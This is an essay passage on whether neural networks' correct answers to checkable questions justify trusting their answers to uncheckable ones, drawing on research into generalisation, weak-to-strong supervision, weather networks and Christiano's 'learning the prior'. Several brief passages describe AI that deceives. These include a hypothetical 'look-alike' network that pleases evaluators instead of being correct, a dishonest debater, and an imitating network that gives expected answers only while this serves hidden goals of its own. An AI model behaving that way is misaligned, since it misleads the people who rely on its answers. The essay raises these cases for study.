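Some networks do trace scattered facts to a common source. In a 2024 study, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues further trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. Afterwards the model could state that the city was Paris, the one fact that explained all the distances, and use this to answer other questions about the city, although its new training examples never named it. The researchers warned that this ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated facts. The model already knew about Paris, so it only had to recognise the city, which is easier than discovering something new.

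Other networks accumulate partial rules. In another 2024 study, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do arithmetic by combining many such rules. For example, one neuron may respond when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them together usually do. This method is far less elegant than the rotation method that small transformers learned for addition modulo 113.

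Networks are somewhat biased toward simple rules even before training. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied small networks with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules of this type, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If random weights produced every rule equally often, billions of random networks would almost certainly never produce the same rule twice. But some rules appeared repeatedly, and these were mostly simple ones that could be described briefly. Training starts from random weights and stops when it finds weights that fit the data, so a rule is easier to find if more of the possible weights produce it.

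This may explain much of why networks with far more weights than they need still generalise to new data of the same kind. It is weaker support for extrapolation, because the simplest rule that fits the training data is often the wrong one. In a 2020 study, Harshay Shah and colleagues made images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. The two halves always matched, so a network could sort the images by either. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, although the vehicles still matched the correct labels. Some of the bracket networks in the previous section also used too simple a rule, counting brackets and ignoring their order. Elton reports an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that the simplest model that does well on its training data is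 unlikely to do well in new situations, because it has discarded information that only becomes useful there.

Not all networks prefer simple functions. Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that this preference depends on components such as the type of neuron, and that some choices favour more complicated functions. Physicists' preference for laws with few constants is different, since a rule that takes few words to state in physics may be hard to represent with a particular network's neurons, and vice versa.

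Even a strong preference for simple rules can leave many candidates. In a 2022 paper, Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples was a standard model of epidemics, which contains no neural network. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so very different diseases can look the same. For example, the three diseases in this table all grow by 10 per cent a day at first.

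| How long a person stays infectious | New infections per day from one person at the start | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.30 | 6% |
| 10 days | 0.20 | 15% |
| 20 days | 0.15 | 30% |

Early case counts cannot show which row is right, however many are collected, and the rows' predictions for the peak differ by a factor of five. A computer that fits the model to these counts will still return one of the predictions, and which one depends on arbitrary details such as its starting guess.

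D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in networks for image recognition, medical diagnosis and language. They trained fifty copies of a standard image network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on some distorted photographs varied many times more. They also trained several copies of a network to detect eye disease in diabetics and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. These copies were about equally accurate on images from familiar cameras but differed more on the new one. In both experiments, the ordinary test results were not enough to pick the copy that would do best on the unfamiliar images.

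Their findings are compatible with a preference for simple rules. Such a preference makes some rules much more likely than others but seldom leaves only one possibility. In a problem like addition modulo 113, where one compact rule covers every case and partial rules do badly, copies of a network tend to learn similar methods. In ordinary photographs, many combinations of clues work, so what a network learns depends more on chance. Extrapolation is therefore safer where there is reason to think the subject has a single compact rule, the training examples are varied enough to rule out shortcuts, and the network's design makes the rule easy to learn. Physics often meets the first condition, but people usually cannot tell whether a question about human behaviour does.

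Training several copies of a network can expose errors, since copies that disagree about a question cannot all be right. But agreement is weak evidence when all the copies have the same biases and training data. All of Shah's networks relied on the digits, for instance, so they would have made the same mistakes. Teney and others reported in 2022 that they could train networks to rely on different features from one another, and that some of these networks did better on altered images than an ordinary network. This produces a wider range of candidates, but choosing among them requires information that the original training data do not contain.

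Epidemiologists can get that information by following a few patients to find out how long each stays infectious, and so choose a row of the table before the peak arrives. This works because the constant in their model, like the tilt of the Earth's axis, stands for something that can be measured separately. An individual weight in a network usually doesn't, so no separate measurement can show whether training has given it the right value.

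## Do correct predictions on checkable questions earn trust on uncheckable ones?

Epidemiologists can check how long patients stay infectious, but nobody can check a network's weights one at a time, so people usually judge a network by how often its answers are right. Scientists judge theories in a similar way, but some correct predictions count for more than others. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition held by the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, calculated that if Fresnel were right, a bright spot would appear in the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought this was absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and saw the spot. Fresnel won the prize, and physics teachers still tell the story to show how much one successful prediction can raise confidence in a theory.

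### Predicting a fact and fitting it

Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if it accommodated it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers called a theory's consequence a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Timing turned out to be a poor way to distinguish the two. Einstein knew about the unexplained motion of Mercury's orbit long before he finished general relativity, so by this definition his theory only accommodated it. But the theory contains no constant that he could have adjusted to fit it, and most physicists count the orbit's motion among the theory's best evidence. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that what matters is whether anybody used the fact to build the theory.

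A theory can agree equally well with a fact it predicted and a fact it was built to fit. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the prediction can still be better evidence, because a theory built to fit known facts may overfit, meaning that it fits the accidental errors in particular measurements along with the pattern behind them. Suppose the true rule is doubling, and six slightly inaccurate measurements at x = 0 to 5 give −0.1, 2.1, 3.9, 6.1, 7.9 and 10.1. One analyst fits a straight line, which has two adjustable constants and misses the points by up to 0.13. Another fits a curve with six constants, which passes exactly through every point. At x = 6 the true value is 12. The line predicts about 12.06, but the curve predicts 18.3, an error of 6.3, because it was fitted exactly to measurements that were each off by 0.1.

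A seventh measurement would therefore show that the curve overfits. But if the second analyst had already had that measurement, a curve with seven constants would have passed through it too. Unlike a perfect fit, a correct prediction is evidence that the analyst didn't overfit. Hitchcock and Sober tentatively propose that accommodation is a bad method only when it doesn't guard against overfitting. If we know that the analyst was committed to a straight line, it makes little difference whether the seventh measurement came before or after the fit.

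Networks don't follow this pattern, since they often predict well despite having far more weights than they need. *What is overfitting* (2021) quotes Mikhail Belkin's observation that "fitting noisy training data exactly does not necessarily result in poor generalization", and notes that this puzzles only people who expect simpler models to generalise better. How closely a network fits its training data therefore doesn't show whether it has overfitted, so new questions matter even more for judging networks than theories.

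Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that prediction also has a drawback, because data are more likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if a theory predicted them than if it was developed to fit them. People who have announced a prediction have a motive to see it come true, but nobody can have adjusted the data to suit a theory that didn't exist yet. Similarly, a company that writes test questions after finishing its model can choose questions that the model handles well, perhaps without meaning to.

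### Test questions, new kinds of question and surprises

Developers usually test a network on held-out questions, which they set aside at random from the same collection as the training examples. Correct answers show that the network has done more than memorise its examples, but they are evidence only about questions from the same source.

Even this requires that nobody used the questions in building the network. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who passes off data she already had as a successful prediction. It suggests that people object because she is claiming more support for her theory than she has. Developers can overstate their support in the same way by accident. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, notes that most research on networks has relied on a few popular datasets, so people who have read about a test set may choose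 designs that suit it. He says that, strictly speaking, they should then test their networks on something else. The damage can be smaller than this suggests. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that had done best on the old set generally did best on the new one too. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs, not to years of repeated testing on the old ones.

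Questions of a new kind differ from the training examples in some way that matters, like the strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order. These are better evidence about extrapolation, but it is easy to overestimate how many new kinds a network has faced, since a thousand wrongly ordered strings are all of one kind. If a network succeeds on ten kinds chosen at random from all those that matter, it could still fail on up to 26 per cent of the others, by the same calculation that the first section applied to 120 test cases. In practice nobody chooses the kinds at random, because people can only include kinds whose answers they can check.

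Surprises like Poisson's bright spot count for even more, because the experts' expectations represent the rival theories that the new one has to beat. Surprises can also reveal whether a network has only learned what experts would say. Such a network would pass a test whose answers came from experts, but fail where the experts expected the wrong answer, or had none, and later found the right one. Andrei Lupas's laboratory in Germany had spent about ten years trying to work out the shape of a protein. It had X-ray measurements but couldn't interpret them, so it couldn't have taught a network the answer. In 2020 the network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape, and with that prediction as a starting point, the laboratory solved the structure in about half an hour.

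Stories like this have to be read alongside the failures, which get less attention. If a network makes a hundred daring predictions and five come true, those five will look remarkable to anyone who hasn't heard about the other 95.

### What a hundred right answers can rule out

Suppose a network could be one of three kinds. An accurate network is right on every question. A sloppy network is right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of question. A look-alike is right on every question people can check and wrong on those they can't. For example, it might have learned to judge whether careful readers would accept an argument. This gives the same answers as judging whether the argument is correct, until the arguments become too long or subtle for those readers.

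We can use Bayes's theorem to revise the probability of each type of network after a test. We multiply each probability by the chance that a network of that type would pass, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. An accurate network and a look-alike are both certain to pass a hundred checks, while a sloppy network has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of passing them all, or about 0.00003. The table starts from invented probabilities of 10, 85 and 5 per cent.

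| Checks passed | Accurate | Sloppy | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% |
| 50 | 64.8% | 2.8% | 32.4% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 0.02% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

The checks nearly rule out the sloppy network. But the odds between the accurate network and the look-alike stay at two to one, however many checks the network passes. The look-alike's probability rises from 5 to 33 per cent because it gains part of the probability that the sloppy network loses.

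Different starting probabilities would change the final figures, but the checks still couldn't change the odds between the accurate network and the look-alike. After a hundred or so checks, trust in the network's uncheckable answers depends almost entirely on how likely people thought a look-alike was beforehand. Theories have look-alikes too, such as the rule in the first section that agrees with doubling at every measured point. Scientists can give most of these low starting odds because they know a mechanism, or because one law already accounts for many other facts.

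Checks are more informative when people choose them to distinguish between hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes and selected its experiments this way. An experiment helps decide between two hypotheses only if they predict different results. By definition, a look-alike gives the same answers as an accurate network on every question people can currently check, but more questions may become checkable. A forecast for 2040 will be checkable in 2040, and a long argument may become checkable if somebody turns it into steps that a computer can verify.

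### Would a network's success otherwise be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the no-miracles argument from theories to networks. Networks often serve the same role in science as theories, since both condense past data and predict new data. Networks do this very successfully, in tasks from classifying images to playing Go and writing code. This success would be miraculous if their internal numbers didn't correspond, at least roughly, to things and laws in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the numbers probably do correspond, and that the computation inside a successful network is a useful guide to the structure of its subject. They expect this to become truer as networks get better at prediction.

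The orbit and Othello networks from the previous section are a serious problem for this conclusion, because they predicted well without learning the law of gravity or keeping track of the whole board. A network's success on a set of questions shows that it has captured what those questions require, which may be much less than the truth about the subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* takes a middle position, that networks often do understand their subjects, because they contain an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction, but that this understanding is only weakly unifying.

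Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to researchers' accounts of a network's mechanism. If an account correctly predicts the network's internal numbers at every layer, and experiments that alter those numbers turn out as the account predicts, it would be a strange coincidence if the account were wrong. This argument is better than the one about the network's answers, because researchers can compare the account with the network on any input, including questions that nobody can answer. But the account only tells them what the network computes, not whether that computation gives the right answer.

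Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, argues that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how common true theories were to begin with. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 theories are true, and 90 per cent of true theories succeed but only 10 per cent of false ones do. Then 9 true theories and 99 false ones will succeed, so only about 8 per cent of the successful theories are true.

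Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann later proposed a version that avoids this fallacy by considering how often theories in a field succeed. Suppose 30 per cent succeed and, as before, true theories succeed 90 per cent of the time and false ones 10 per cent. Then a quarter of the theories must be true, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and a successful theory has a 75 per cent chance of being true. The result depends heavily on how often false theories succeed. If 20 per cent of them do, the same 30 per cent success rate implies that only one theory in seven is true, and a successful theory's chance of being true falls to 43 per cent. For networks, the equivalent figure is how often those that are wrong on uncheckable questions succeed on checkable ones. For look-alikes it is 100 per cent, and then we can't infer from the success rate how many networks are accurate.

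*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", features of a network that would count as representations if they were also about something. Its main claim is that this argument is more plausible than the same researchers' earlier one for full representations. Its example is GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather. The weaker conclusion is easier to defend but less useful for extrapolation, since features that are adequate for ordinary weather may be inadequate for a storm stronger than any on record.

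Scorzato argues that predictions alone, however impressive, never warrant trust in a model. Future data may not resemble past data, and nobody can define a model's limits to account for circumstances nobody has imagined, as the history of Newton's laws shows. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures, and a network may succeed by using a feature that only happens to accompany the right answers.

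Scorzato acknowledges that some of these problems affect ordinary scientific models too, but he thinks scientists can cope with them because their models rest on few assumptions. Many of the constants in a scientific model come from other fields, where they must agree with different evidence. The assumptions also usually state the model's domain in measurable quantities, such as temperature or speed, so a user can decline to predict outside it. People can seldom do this for a network, because they don't know which features it uses. Nor can they rely on the network's confidence, which tends to be more exaggerated the less the input resembles the training data.

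This claim is too strong inside the tested domain, as is Worden's similar claim about the multiplying program. For uncheckable questions, Scorzato's conclusion agrees with the table above, which shows that passing more tests stops helping.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think a good record is enough either. If an AI system recommends a stock, they say, an investor may want reasons based on the company's business as well as the system's past successes, especially if the system might be trying to mislead. They differ from Scorzato mainly on what to add to the record. They want researchers to work out the steps inside the network, which he considers unnecessary. Scientists can't follow the millions of operations in a modern simulation, but they trust it because a few equations determine all those operations. Scorzato would like a similarly short list of conditions that determine how a network behaves,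 whatever its random starting weights, and reports that researchers haven't found one.

However, trust does not always require understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to zero-knowledge proofs, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The friend ends up with excellent grounds for believing her, even though he still can't see any difference. The method works because a cheat would risk being caught in every round, but no question that people can currently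 check would expose a look-alike network.

### Withholding the strongest storms

Researchers can test whether a network's record carries over to harder conditions by withholding those conditions from its training. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a network that forecasts global weather. They trained one version on all the records from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, which have sustained winds of about 178 kilometres an hour or more. For others, they removed these storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested every version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with winds of at least 252 kilometres an hour.

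All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately and typically predicted much weaker ones. The versions trained on strong storms in other regions showed some skill in the region where the researchers had removed them. So the network could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but it couldn't work out from weak storms what strong ones would do.

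Some of the same researchers later found this pattern in a real event. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's highest total in the training data, and GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead. The researchers traced the accurate forecast to comparable storms from other regions in the training data, and found no evidence that the network had extrapolated from weaker ones. Also in 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several networks with the European weather centre's physics-based simulation on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The simulation did better, and the networks' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

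A physics-based simulation has an advantage here because it applies the same equations of motion to the air in every storm. Oliver and colleagues would call those equations the trusted law and the approximate formulas for clouds and rain the embedded models. The simulation can still fail in an extreme storm, but meteorologists know which formulas to suspect.

The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones was close to being a look-alike. Nobody had designed it to mislead, but its accuracy on global weather didn't reveal that it would fail on those cyclones. The researchers discovered the failure only because they had records of the storms they had withheld. They have no such records for a storm stronger than any in history, but their result is a good reason to distrust a network's forecast of one.

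### Easy questions and weak labels

Researchers have run related tests on language models to find out whether people could train models that know more than people do. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on questions with correct answers, then used it to label further questions, and it made some mistakes. They trained one copy of a much larger model on those labels and a second copy on correct answers. They then measured how much of the gap in performance between the small model and the second copy was closed by the first copy. For example, if the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, the first copy 75 per cent and the second copy 90 per cent, the first copy has closed half the gap.

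When a model of about GPT-2's ability supplied the training labels for one of about GPT-4's on language tasks, ordinary training recovered roughly a quarter of the performance gap between them. The researchers raised this to nearly 80 per cent by training the stronger model to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the labels. Results depended on the task, and ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

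Other researchers have trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. In a 2024 study, Peter Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in several ways, including the school grade a question was meant for. Models trained on easy questions usually improved on hard questions by 70 to 100 per cent as much as models trained on hard ones. That year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained models to evaluate solutions to the easier problems in a set of competition mathematics, and found that these evaluators also helped on the harder problems.

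These results are much more encouraging than the cyclone experiment, probably in part because the researchers withheld less. FourCastNet's training data contained no strong storms at all. The hard questions were missing only from the last stage of the language models' training, after the models had trained on vast amounts of text that included explanations at every level. A few easy examples may be enough to show such a model which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues called this problem "pretraining leakage" and warned that it might make their results too optimistic. They also warned that future models may be better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes, which would make training more likely to produce a model that merely reproduces the labels.

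In 2025, Yiyou Sun and colleagues gave a language model further training on mathematical problems and tested it on three kinds of harder ones. It improved considerably on larger versions of the problems it had practised, much less on problems that combined skills it had practised separately, and hardly at all on problems that required a different method from the familiar one. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting limit on their abilities. But it does show that success on one kind of harder problem is weak evidence of success on another.

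In another 2025 study, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gains more from a weak supervisor when the two know different things, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This makes it riskier to have one model check another's answers, because both may make the same mistake, just as two teams of bomb designers who both ignored lithium-7 would have agreed on the wrong yield.

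In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which several copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested new ways of training a strong model on weak labels. The best method recovered about 97 per cent of the gap, while human researchers had recovered about 23 per cent in a week. On new tasks, the method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. It brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used it to train one of its full-sized models. The copies could see the score after each attempt before trying another method, so the 97 per cent was partly accommodation. The later results are closer to predictions, and they are a better guide to how the method will do elsewhere.

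### Two claims from autumn 2026

In all of these experiments somebody knew the right answers. Two recent claims concern results that were supposed to be new to everyone.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer program can check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. Where a Lean proof exists, nobody needs to consider the model's record to trust the result. Scorzato makes the same point about networks that propose materials, drugs or computer code for people to check, arguing that the network only speeds up the search and the independent check has to be reliable. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what they take the theorem to mean, but this is usually much less work than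 checking the proof.

Lean accepts only correct proofs, so every manuscript that passes is correct, however often the model makes mistakes. The checked manuscripts are therefore not a track record that supports the unchecked ones. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, 70 of them correct, and people formalise half of the correct ones in Lean. All 35 checked proofs are correct, but only 35 of the remaining 65 are, so an unchecked proof has a 54 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 70 per cent for the model's proofs overall. To judge the unchecked proofs, readers need to know how many attempts at formalisation failed because the proof was wrong. Specialists could also check a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts, which would support an estimate for the rest and extend the tested domain to kinds of mathematics that are hard to express in Lean.

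The other claim came from Anthropic, which said on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Biochemists can test whether the system works as described, regardless of its origin. But the origin affects how much the discovery should raise confidence in Claude's next biological claim, particularly one that no laboratory can test soon.

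This depends on what the shared findings contained. Claude's answer was not a prediction if they included the conclusion, but if they included only some of the pieces, Claude may have done something valuable by combining them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes how in 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that no publication had directly linked to fish oil. New hypotheses like this can go unnoticed in the literature because nobody can read all of it. A model that finds them is very useful, but its success is evidence that it can combine existing knowledge, and only weak evidence that it can answer questions that knowledge doesn't cover.

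It is much harder to establish what a model has received through its training text and its conversations with scientists than to establish that Einstein knew about Mercury's anomalous orbit, so the safest approach is to arrange the test in advance. The organisers of CASP, a regular protein-prediction contest, collect structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and contestants submit their predictions without seeing them. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's typical error for the backbone of a protein was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. The network could not have achieved this by relying on answers it had already been given. Such a contest is possible only for questions that somebody has already answered but not published.

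## Could people take a theory out of the model and apply it themselves?

An astronomer can use Newton's law without trusting Newton, because she can read it, judge whether it makes sense, and calculate for herself where a comet will be next year. Users of a network usually see only its answers, and they can't tell from its record on questions they can check whether it is accurate on the ones they can't. Some researchers have therefore proposed using machine learning to find patterns in more data than anyone can read and produce an explanation that people can understand. People would then apply that explanation outside the tested domain themselves.

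### Letting people do the extrapolating

Christiano made the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Learning the prior* (2020), a month after his post on inaccessible information. When developers train a network on one set of questions and use it on another, its answers to the new questions depend on its inductive bias. He argues that this bias comes from accidents, such as which weights the training procedure finds most easily, and is nothing like the judgment of a sensible person who has studied the same data.

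Suppose the answered questions are forecasts from the past few years and the new ones concern the next few years. If there are only a few of each, a person can study the old forecasts and answer the new questions without a network. If there are too many new questions, people can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to answer the rest as they would. The network then only has to imitate people on questions from the same source as those it trained on, because people have already applied what they learned from the old questions to the new ones.

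The difficult case is when there are billions of old forecasts, far too many to study. Christiano would give people a few pages of background, called z, which might contain methods for projecting trends, assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. People would answer each question as if everything in z were true. A computer would search for the z with the highest value of

score(z) = log prior(z) + sum of log p(y | x, z).

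Here prior(z) is the probability people assign to z before seeing the data, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts z assigns to y, the right answer to question x. The sum covers all the old questions. The formula is Bayes's theorem in logarithms. People can't make these judgments billions of times, so networks learn to imitate them from examples. When the search ends, people use the best z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network trained on their answers answers the rest.

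Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained it in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation. In her example, people who don't know dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. Suppose there are 200 labelled photographs, 20 of them show huskies, and no other dog is on snow. Suppose also that people give the right label a probability of 95 per cent when the explanation they accept fits the photograph, and 5 per cent when it doesn't. These figures and the priors in the table are invented.

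| Explanation z | Prior | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big, fluffy dogs that resemble wolves | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −10.3 | −14.9 |
| A picture with a white lower half shows a husky | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −10.3 | −24.1 |
| Huskies are small dogs with short hair | 1 in 20 | −3.0 | −69.1 | −72.1 |

The rule about wolf-like dogs and the rule about white pictures fit the photographs equally well. The gap of nine units between them comes entirely from people's judgment that a breed's name depends on the dog. People who follow the winning rule, the one about wolf-like dogs, will recognise a husky on grass.

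Data can still outweigh this judgment. Suppose the training set gains fifteen blurred photographs of huskies on snow. People who go by the dog's build give the right label a probability of only 50 per cent on these, while people who go by the snow still give it 95 per cent. The rule about white pictures would then have the higher score. So the method needs varied training photographs as well as sensible people.

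Christiano also wants z to express uncertainty. This matters when several accounts fit the evidence equally well, as with the three diseases that spread equally fast at first. If z contained a single infectious period, people would be relying on an arbitrary guess. Given a range of periods, they would forecast a suitably wide range of peaks.

Asking an ordinary network to explain its answers would be much easier, but its explanations might have little to do with how it reached them. In Christiano's scheme, people have to use z to make predictions, so a z that merely sounds good will score badly. The network that imitates them is trained only to predict what a person with z would say, not to be right, so storing facts of its own about dogs wouldn't help it in training.

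Random samples usually miss rare failures, as Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post. Suppose the network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a disastrous answer to any question. If people label 1,000 questions and the network then answers 10,000 more, there is a 90 per cent chance that no disastrous answer appears in the first 1,000 and a 63 per cent chance that at least one appears afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method only guarantees good answers on average, but thought the method was still progress, because without it people wouldn't know which answers to the new questions were good.

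### Is human judgment good enough?

People are often poor judges of which claims about the world are plausible, which is one reason they need science. Plenty of data can make up for this in the score. If people think one explanation is a trillion times less plausible than another, but it makes each observation twice as probable, the two will score about the same after 40 observations. Quantum mechanics strikes most people as absurd, but it would still score far better than its rivals because it fits so many measurements better.

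Human judgment matters most when the data can't decide between explanations, including when they differ only on questions nobody can check. Suppose a computer in 1860 had produced two explanations that fit Mercury's orbit, an unseen planet and Einstein's curved spacetime. After their success in predicting Neptune, astronomers would probably have chosen the planet, and their predictions would have been wrong wherever Einstein's theory differs from Newton's.

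These imaginary astronomers would at least have known of Einstein's theory, so they could have looked for a measurement that distinguishes the two theories. A computer search might therefore reduce Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. There is also no obviously better judge than people, since the alternative is to rely on a network's inductive bias. If people came to trust that bias more than their own judgment on some subject, they could adopt it for that subject.

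### Explanations too large to judge

An explanation that contains everything a large network has learned would be far longer than a few pages. But someone answering a particular question might need only a small part of it, just as a person identifying a dog needs only the descriptions of similar dogs. Christiano suggests that z could be a whole library, and that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a person, each quoting the passages that help its case. However, the score also depends on the probability that all of z is true, which is much harder to judge in pieces.

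The main difficulty is that the statements in z overlap. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gives an example in *Learning the smooth prior*, with four sentences that describe a husky in slightly different words and a fifth saying that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. The four husky sentences are true or false together, so the chance that all five are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Treating them as five independent claims would give 59 per cent.

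This error grows with the size of z. If z contains 10,000 statements, each 90 per cent likely, its log prior is about −1,054 if the statements are separate, but about −0.1 if they are all paraphrases of one statement. In the husky example, the two best explanations differed by only nine units, so a small misjudgment of how much the statements overlap could decide the result. People can't avoid the problem by sorting the statements into separate groups, because a network can generate a long series of sentences whose topic changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes.

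People usually deal with complicated claims by considering a few statements at a time. Irving asks whether these judgments could be combined into a probability for the whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can fail. If the claims are that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4", each pair has a 25 per cent chance of being true together, and so do all three. If "2 or 3" replaces "1 or 4", each pair still has a 25 per cent chance, but the three can't all be true. A person who looks only at pairs can't tell a possible explanation from an impossible one, and a dishonest debater could exploit this.

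In the discussion after Irving's notes, Rohin Shah suggests splitting z in half repeatedly until the debaters disagree about a single sentence. A person would then judge how likely that sentence is, given the rest. Irving replies that he doesn't know what such a debate would look like, and that his failure to find one is some evidence that it may not exist. But he thinks an approximate method could be good enough if people understood how it fails and left a margin for error. Christiano makes a point that seems more useful, which is that people may find it easier to compare two explanations than to give either one a probability. If two versions of z differ in one sentence, most of the overlap is the same in both and cancels out.

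Solving this problem would have a benefit similar to unification. Irving uses an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A system that answers the two questions separately could recommend both policies. If people answered both from the same z, its statement about supply would rule out one of the policies, just as one constant for gravity has to fit both the stone and the Moon. Irving doesn't vouch for the economics, but the example shows how a shared explanation can expose contradictions that people can't see by looking at each answer alone.

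### When words are not enough

Some knowledge is hard to express in words. People learn to recognise a breed better from a few pictures than from a long description, and nobody knows how to write instructions that would let a person work out the shape of a protein. One variant of the proposal therefore makes z a network with notes on what its parts do, which might include one neuron that detects pointed ears and another that detects a fluffy coat. People would run the network on a new photograph, see which neurons were active, and choose a label.

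However, the notes may be wrong. A neuron that detects snow could have the note "husky" without any loss of accuracy on the labelled photographs. People are supposed to notice that this neuron responds to white areas and ignores ears and coats, and therefore give the annotated network a low prior. They can do this only if they can tell what each part responds to, which is often hard even for specialists in mechanistic interpretability.

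About a year after his original post, Christiano had come to expect z to be about as large as the network it was meant to replace, and to look quite a lot like that network's weights. He wrote that this seemed really hard and might in some sense just restate the original problem. Spending one second on each weight of an eight-billion-weight network would take a person about 250 years. Irving also thought z would probably be the weights themselves. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Barnes as saying that researchers didn't have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", although she thought the direction was right. It adds that even a network trained to imitate people might have goals of its own and give the expected answers only while doing so served them.

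If z is close to the weights, the proposal is similar to an older one called Microscope AI. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* credits it to Olah, an interpretability researcher. People would train a network to predict some body of data, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make decisions themselves instead of acting on the network's outputs. Olah contrasts using Google Translate with having access to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. Imitative generalisation searches for understandable explanations from the start, whereas Microscope AI looks for them in a trained network.

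Olah imagines translating a network into computer code that people can read, even if the code is as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He had found that better image networks often contained clearer concepts than weaker ones, and he expected this trend to continue until networks reached roughly human ability. Beyond that, he thought, their concepts would remain clear but become alien to people. If he is right, the method will work least well on the questions where people have the most to learn. Olah also thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act directly. People who make a few important decisions a year would have time to study a network first, but a robot that has to adjust its grip many times a second could not wait for people to do that.

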